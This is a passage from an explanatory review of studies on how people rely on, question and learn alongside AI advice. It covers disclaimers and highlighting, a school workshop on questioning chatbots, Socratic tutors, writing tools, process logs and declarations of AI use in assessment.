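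Users found the questions about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its customers would have picked the less effective one. But the main result concerns overreliance, and people who question a plan's assumptions might also reject more good drafts.

### Changing how the answer looks

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of presenting advice from a language model. Each of the 400 American participants answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

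A quarter of the participants got plain advice. The others got one of these versions:

- The disclaimer version ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- The highlighted version marked in red or pink the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- The implied version argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

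The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance the most, but people who saw them also tended to follow less of the right advice. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the first column by the second, and only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (p = 0.04).

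None of the versions did so on the jars. The implied version left the last multiplication to the reader, and many people skipped it. If any movement toward the advice counts as reliance, people given this version relied on 67% of the helpful advice, compared with 91% for people given plain advice. They also relied on less of the unhelpful advice (57% against 85%), so most of the change was a general drop in reliance.

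The disclaimer did surprisingly well for one sentence, but the result may not hold up. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times across the two tasks. If none of the versions worked and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result this strong. The researchers had also asked participants not to consult other sources, so participants could not follow the advice to verify, and the disclaimer at most made them think again. Blanchard and colleagues review other trials of general warnings, which mostly found weak effects. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

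None of the versions significantly improved accuracy on the logic questions. Participants got 36% right alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the advice had it. Their confidence also rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had chosen well. Attaching confidence scores to answers has the same aim as highlighting, but participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study followed such labels even when they were almost useless.

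### Teaching students to question a chatbot

A lesson might change how people deal with every AI answer they read afterwards, whereas a warning has to work each time. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt.

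Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out some of the necessary information, but the pupils didn't know this. The problems were on paper, so pupils couldn't paste them in.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good prompts | 74% | 79% |
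| Accepted poor prompts | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils from the workshop accepted fewer poor prompts, which could mean either better discrimination or more suspicion. To separate the two, Clerc and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of good prompts a pupil accepted, and $F$ is the share of poor prompts they accepted. $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A pupil who accepts both kinds equally often scores zero, however many they accept. The average score was 0.53 for pupils from the workshop and 0.28 for the others, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

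There is better evidence that the workshop changed what pupils did next. They asked about twice as many follow-up questions after a poor prompt, and their opinions of the chatbot's answers depended more on whether the prompt was good. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may have helped pupils act on doubts they would have had anyway. That seems plausible, and would be useful even if pupils noticed no more problems than before.

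The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. The analysis leaves out another 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Everyone had the chatbot during the test, so it measured only assisted performance. It can't show whether the pupils understood more science or would still question a chatbot a month later. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course on AI did not reduce overreliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations.

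Pupils in the workshop practiced on a few examples. In the puzzle experiments, people who received payment and immediate feedback rejected more wrong answers, but a school can't easily provide either after every question a pupil asks a chatbot.

### Correcting one's own mistakes

People who know a subject can catch more of an AI's mistakes, so teaching the subject can also improve their judgment. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether an AI teaches better by explaining mistakes or by helping learners correct them. They recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write a simple equation for the amount of fencing around a field. Participants practiced on three problems and had to attempt each one before getting any feedback.

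In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides $x$ and $y$. One of the sides of length $x$ has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. A participant wrote $x + 2y = 500$, which leaves out one whole side. The AI tutor asked what the perimeter would be if there were no gate, and the participant answered $2x + 2y$. When the tutor asked about the gate, the participant removed a whole side again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it, and the participant arrived at the right answer:

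$$2x + 2y - 10 = 500$$

A Socratic tutor asks questions and holds back the answer. In an experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, some participants used a chatbot that worked in much the same way, giving guided hints. Others saw only the correct equation, the equation with a general explanation, or both of these plus an explanation of their own mistake. Everyone then took a test without the tutor.

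Participants who used the Socratic tutor corrected 131 of their 206 errors during the conversations. On three test questions that were harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had read explanations, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). They did no better on two questions that went beyond what they had practiced. Explanations of a person's own mistake, a selling point of many AI tutors, did not significantly improve scores compared with general explanations.

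Before the test, Asher and colleagues also asked participants how well the session had prepared them. The Socratic group rated its preparation 0.52 standard deviations higher than the groups that read explanations did. It had learned more, at least about problems like those it had practiced, but its advantage in ratings was about twice its advantage in scores. Standard deviations of ratings and of test scores aren't strictly comparable, so this is only a rough sign of overconfidence.

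More worryingly, people who received any kind of explanation, including those with the Socratic tutor, felt 0.33 standard deviations better prepared than people who saw only the correct equation, but they did not score significantly higher on any part of the test. A course that chose its teaching methods by asking students how much they had learned might therefore adopt explanations that add little to learning.

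The Socratic sessions took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about seven for the others. The extra time may explain some of the benefit, and six more minutes of problems might have helped just as much. The test came immediately afterward, and its questions contained no AI mistakes to catch. The experiment is evidence that an AI can help people learn something they could later use to check an answer, but it didn't test whether they would.

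### Tools and feedback for writing

Writing has no answer key, so researchers who study it rely more on records of what students did and on students' own accounts. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 49 first-year students at an American university a tool called VISAR to use for a week while revising essays. Students could draw a map of their claims and evidence, and the map changed along with the text. They could also ask AI to suggest ideas, evidence or counterarguments, point out weaknesses in their logic, or write a new draft.

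About 71% of recorded actions were edits to the map, and 6% were requests for a new draft. Yang and colleagues conclude that students naturally choose features that keep them thinking. But an instructor had first shown them those features in class. Students also used the map far more in four of the 66 writing sessions than in the rest, so a few heavy users may account for much of the 71%.

An experienced writing teacher graded 37 of the essays. Students who asked more often for evidence, counterarguments or weaknesses tended to state clearer claims, and students who used the map more dealt better with opposing views. Those who asked for more new drafts tended to make weaker arguments. Students who made one standard deviation more of these requests tended to score about 0.9 points lower on claims, where the average was 3.9. This pattern fits the idea that students who leave the drafting to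 AI also leave the reasoning to it. However, students with weak arguments may also ask for more drafts because they are unhappy with what they have.

Fourteen students took the same eight-question quiz on argument before and after the session, and their average rose from 5.8 to 7.5. No comparison group took the quiz twice without using the tool, so the gain may come from the class or from having seen the questions before.

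Yang and colleagues also interviewed four students and two instructors. One student who had come across unreliable AI references said, "you do need to check more carefully". Interviews can reveal reasons for checking that logs would miss, such as an invented author, but they don't measure how often a student checks, and four volunteers can't show how common the habit is.

In Zhu, Wang and Searsmith's *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), students' self-reports and logs give rather different impressions of them. Ten graduate students wrote a literature review over eight weeks. An AI reviewer graded their drafts against a rubric and answered questions. Classmates then commented on the revised versions. After each round, the students wrote about how they had used the feedback.

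Zhu and colleagues coded the students' conversations with the AI and rated most of the engagement as shallow or absent. Three students sent 14 to 17 messages each, and nobody else sent more than five. One of the three mostly wanted simpler explanations or the one change that would raise a score. Yet the students' reflections sound thoughtful. Students wrote that AI was good at matching a draft to the rubric but missed the context, while classmates understood what they were trying to do. Several said they verified what the AI told them.

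The reflections may still be sincere, since people can check an AI's suggestion without typing anything to it. But students wrote them for a course that encouraged critical use of AI, so they knew what a good reflection should contain. The French pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking were also almost unrelated to how well they did.

One student, Ethan, argued with the AI when it suggested adding more theories to his paper. When a classmate later suggested a theory he had already considered and rejected, he replied, "Oh, good idea!" He still left it out because he didn't want the paper to be too theoretical. Feedback from two sources gave him a reason to reconsider his decision and explain it. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether combining AI and peer feedback improved students' judgment more than either alone would have.

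### Assessing the process

A teacher who sees only a finished memo can't tell whether the student considered the recession and ruled it out, or never noticed that the AI had removed it. If the grade depends only on the memo, the student has little reason to record which of these happened.

Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), published *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future* (Lodge, de Barba and colleagues, 2026) on June 24, 2026. The document recommends assessing both how students work and what they produce. The evidence could include dated edits, the sources students used, their exchanges with AI and their assessments of their own work. In one example, engineering students design a sensor system with AI. At short checkpoints, they justify their decisions to rely on the AI or override it, and they compare its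 output with engineering standards.

A decision log can do the same for a piece of writing. The planning student's log might look like this:

| AI suggestion | Decision | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth limits slowed farmland loss in two counties | Rejected | A recession began in the same year | Looked for a county with a recession but no limit |
| Growth limits can raise house prices | Accepted with a qualification | The effect depends on how much building land is left | Opened the cited study |
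| Shorter sentences | Accepted | The claims are the same | Compared the two versions claim by claim |

The teacher can now discuss the student's reasons, including bad reasons for good decisions. The log also makes some omissions easier to see, because a student who never noticed the change about the recession will have no entry for it. But a log takes time to keep, and a student could ask a chatbot to invent one.

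Oral questioning makes that harder. Suppose a log has 12 entries and the student can't really explain four of them. If the teacher picks three at random, the chance of including at least one of the four is

$$1 - \frac{8}{12} \times \frac{7}{11} \times \frac{6}{10} \approx 75\%$$

A student who expects to be questioned has a good reason to understand every entry. The teacher can ask what evidence would change a decision, or how it would apply to another county, since those answers are hard to memorize. Ten minutes per student comes to over 33 hours for a class of 200, so the teacher of a large course may have to question only a sample. Some students know the subject well but speak badly under pressure or in a second language. A student who studies the memo thoroughly the night before could also pass without having used any judgment while writing it.

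Edit histories have a similar weakness, because a student can slowly retype an AI text and make a few changes. Lodge and colleagues warn that process evidence isn't a foolproof way to show learning, and that close surveillance could undermine the independence it is supposed to encourage. They cite a 2023 study in which records of students' planning and rereading helped to predict the quality of their writing. This finding is a reason to collect such records, but it doesn't show that they reveal good judgment about AI. Lodge and colleagues describe their proposals as aspirational, and TEQSA does not make them binding.

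They therefore want universities to keep secure assessment, meaning tasks done under conditions that give good assurance that the student did the work. The regulator, TEQSA, had already set out ways to organize this in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025). Universities can assure learning across a whole degree, within each unit of study, or by a mixture of the two. Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* reports that the unit-level approach requires at least one secure task per unit. It also quotes the regulator's reason, that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible".

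A supervised exam is the simplest secure task, but it can't show how students work with a chatbot unless they can use one during the exam. Lodge (2025), in *From Compass to Map*, warns that returning to exams may verify what students have learned without helping them learn in a way that lasts. A course could combine unsupervised and supervised work by letting students write the farmland memo with AI, then supervising them while they revise it in response to a new fact, such as a factory closing in one of the neighboring counties.

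### What students can declare

Universities often ask students to declare how they used AI. A declaration can record which tool a student used and for what, and writing one may prompt the student to think about whether the use was allowed. It is a much less reliable record of what the AI contributed.

Someone can leave out an AI contribution because they never noticed it. If the planning student declared that a chatbot had "improved the wording" of the memo, the student would be honestly describing the request, but the declaration would be false because the chatbot also changed a claim about farmland and removed the mention of the recession. Ideas are harder to trace than sentences. After a week of discussing a topic with a chatbot, few people could say whether an argument first came from them or the chatbot.

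Students can also misjudge their own contribution to the work, as the novices in Ma and colleagues' study did. A longer declaration will add detail but won't correct this error, because students will write it from the same faulty memory.

Declarations of AI use also have an incentive problem. If honest students fear a penalty and dishonest ones leave the form blank, declarations mostly show who is honest. Students who find the rules vague may declare too much or nothing at all.

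Saved drafts solve part of the problem. If the student keeps the version from before the chatbot saw it, anyone can compare it with the later one and find the missing recession without relying on the student's memory. The student can then keep the declaration short and spend the time explaining the changes that matter. But a comparison can't show which ideas AI supplied before the first draft, which is a good reason for students to write down a few thoughts before opening the chatbot.

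### Effort and continued use

Most of these methods require extra work, which people can often avoid by switching to an ordinary chatbot. A method that improves judgment modestly may therefore do more good than a stronger one that people abandon. If one design prevents 20 errors per 100 decisions but only 40% of users keep it on, it prevents 8 per 100 across all users. A weaker design that prevents 10 per 100, but that 90% of users keep on, prevents 9.

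Buçinca and colleagues expected people to prefer the designs that let them overrely, and Ghosh and colleagues report that people often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the comparison of three kinds of advice, people rated all the modified versions less helpful than plain advice. The implied answers also took much longer to use, nearly doubling the relative time on the jars. People using Eleftheriou and colleagues' redesigned chatbots skipped many of the quizzes when they could.

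Students can make little use of an AI tutor when it is optional. In a trial by Oreopoulos and Low, which Asher and colleagues describe, eighteen middle schools built Khanmigo, an AI tutor meant to guide students without giving answers, into daily math sessions for two years. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced and used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as from similar practice without generative AI.

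Extra effort doesn't always put people off, however. Asher and colleagues predicted that Socratic tutoring would feel more burdensome than reading explanations, since it took nearly twice as long, but participants found it less draining, less frustrating and more interesting. They may have enjoyed solving problems they had first got wrong, and those who corrected more of their errors reported a better experience. The tutor also started the conversation after each answer, so participants didn't have to decide to ask for help. But they were paid to finish a single session of about 20 minutes, so the study offers little evidence of whether they would choose the same tutor on their own with an assignment due.

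A forcing step is probably easier to keep up if it is used selectively. If the step takes two minutes and someone asks AI 40 questions a day, using it every time would take 80 minutes, and most people would soon switch it off. Using it only for the two answers that matter most would take four minutes. The planning student could skip the step when asking the chatbot to fix commas, but write down an estimate and a reason before asking for any figure that will go to the county board.
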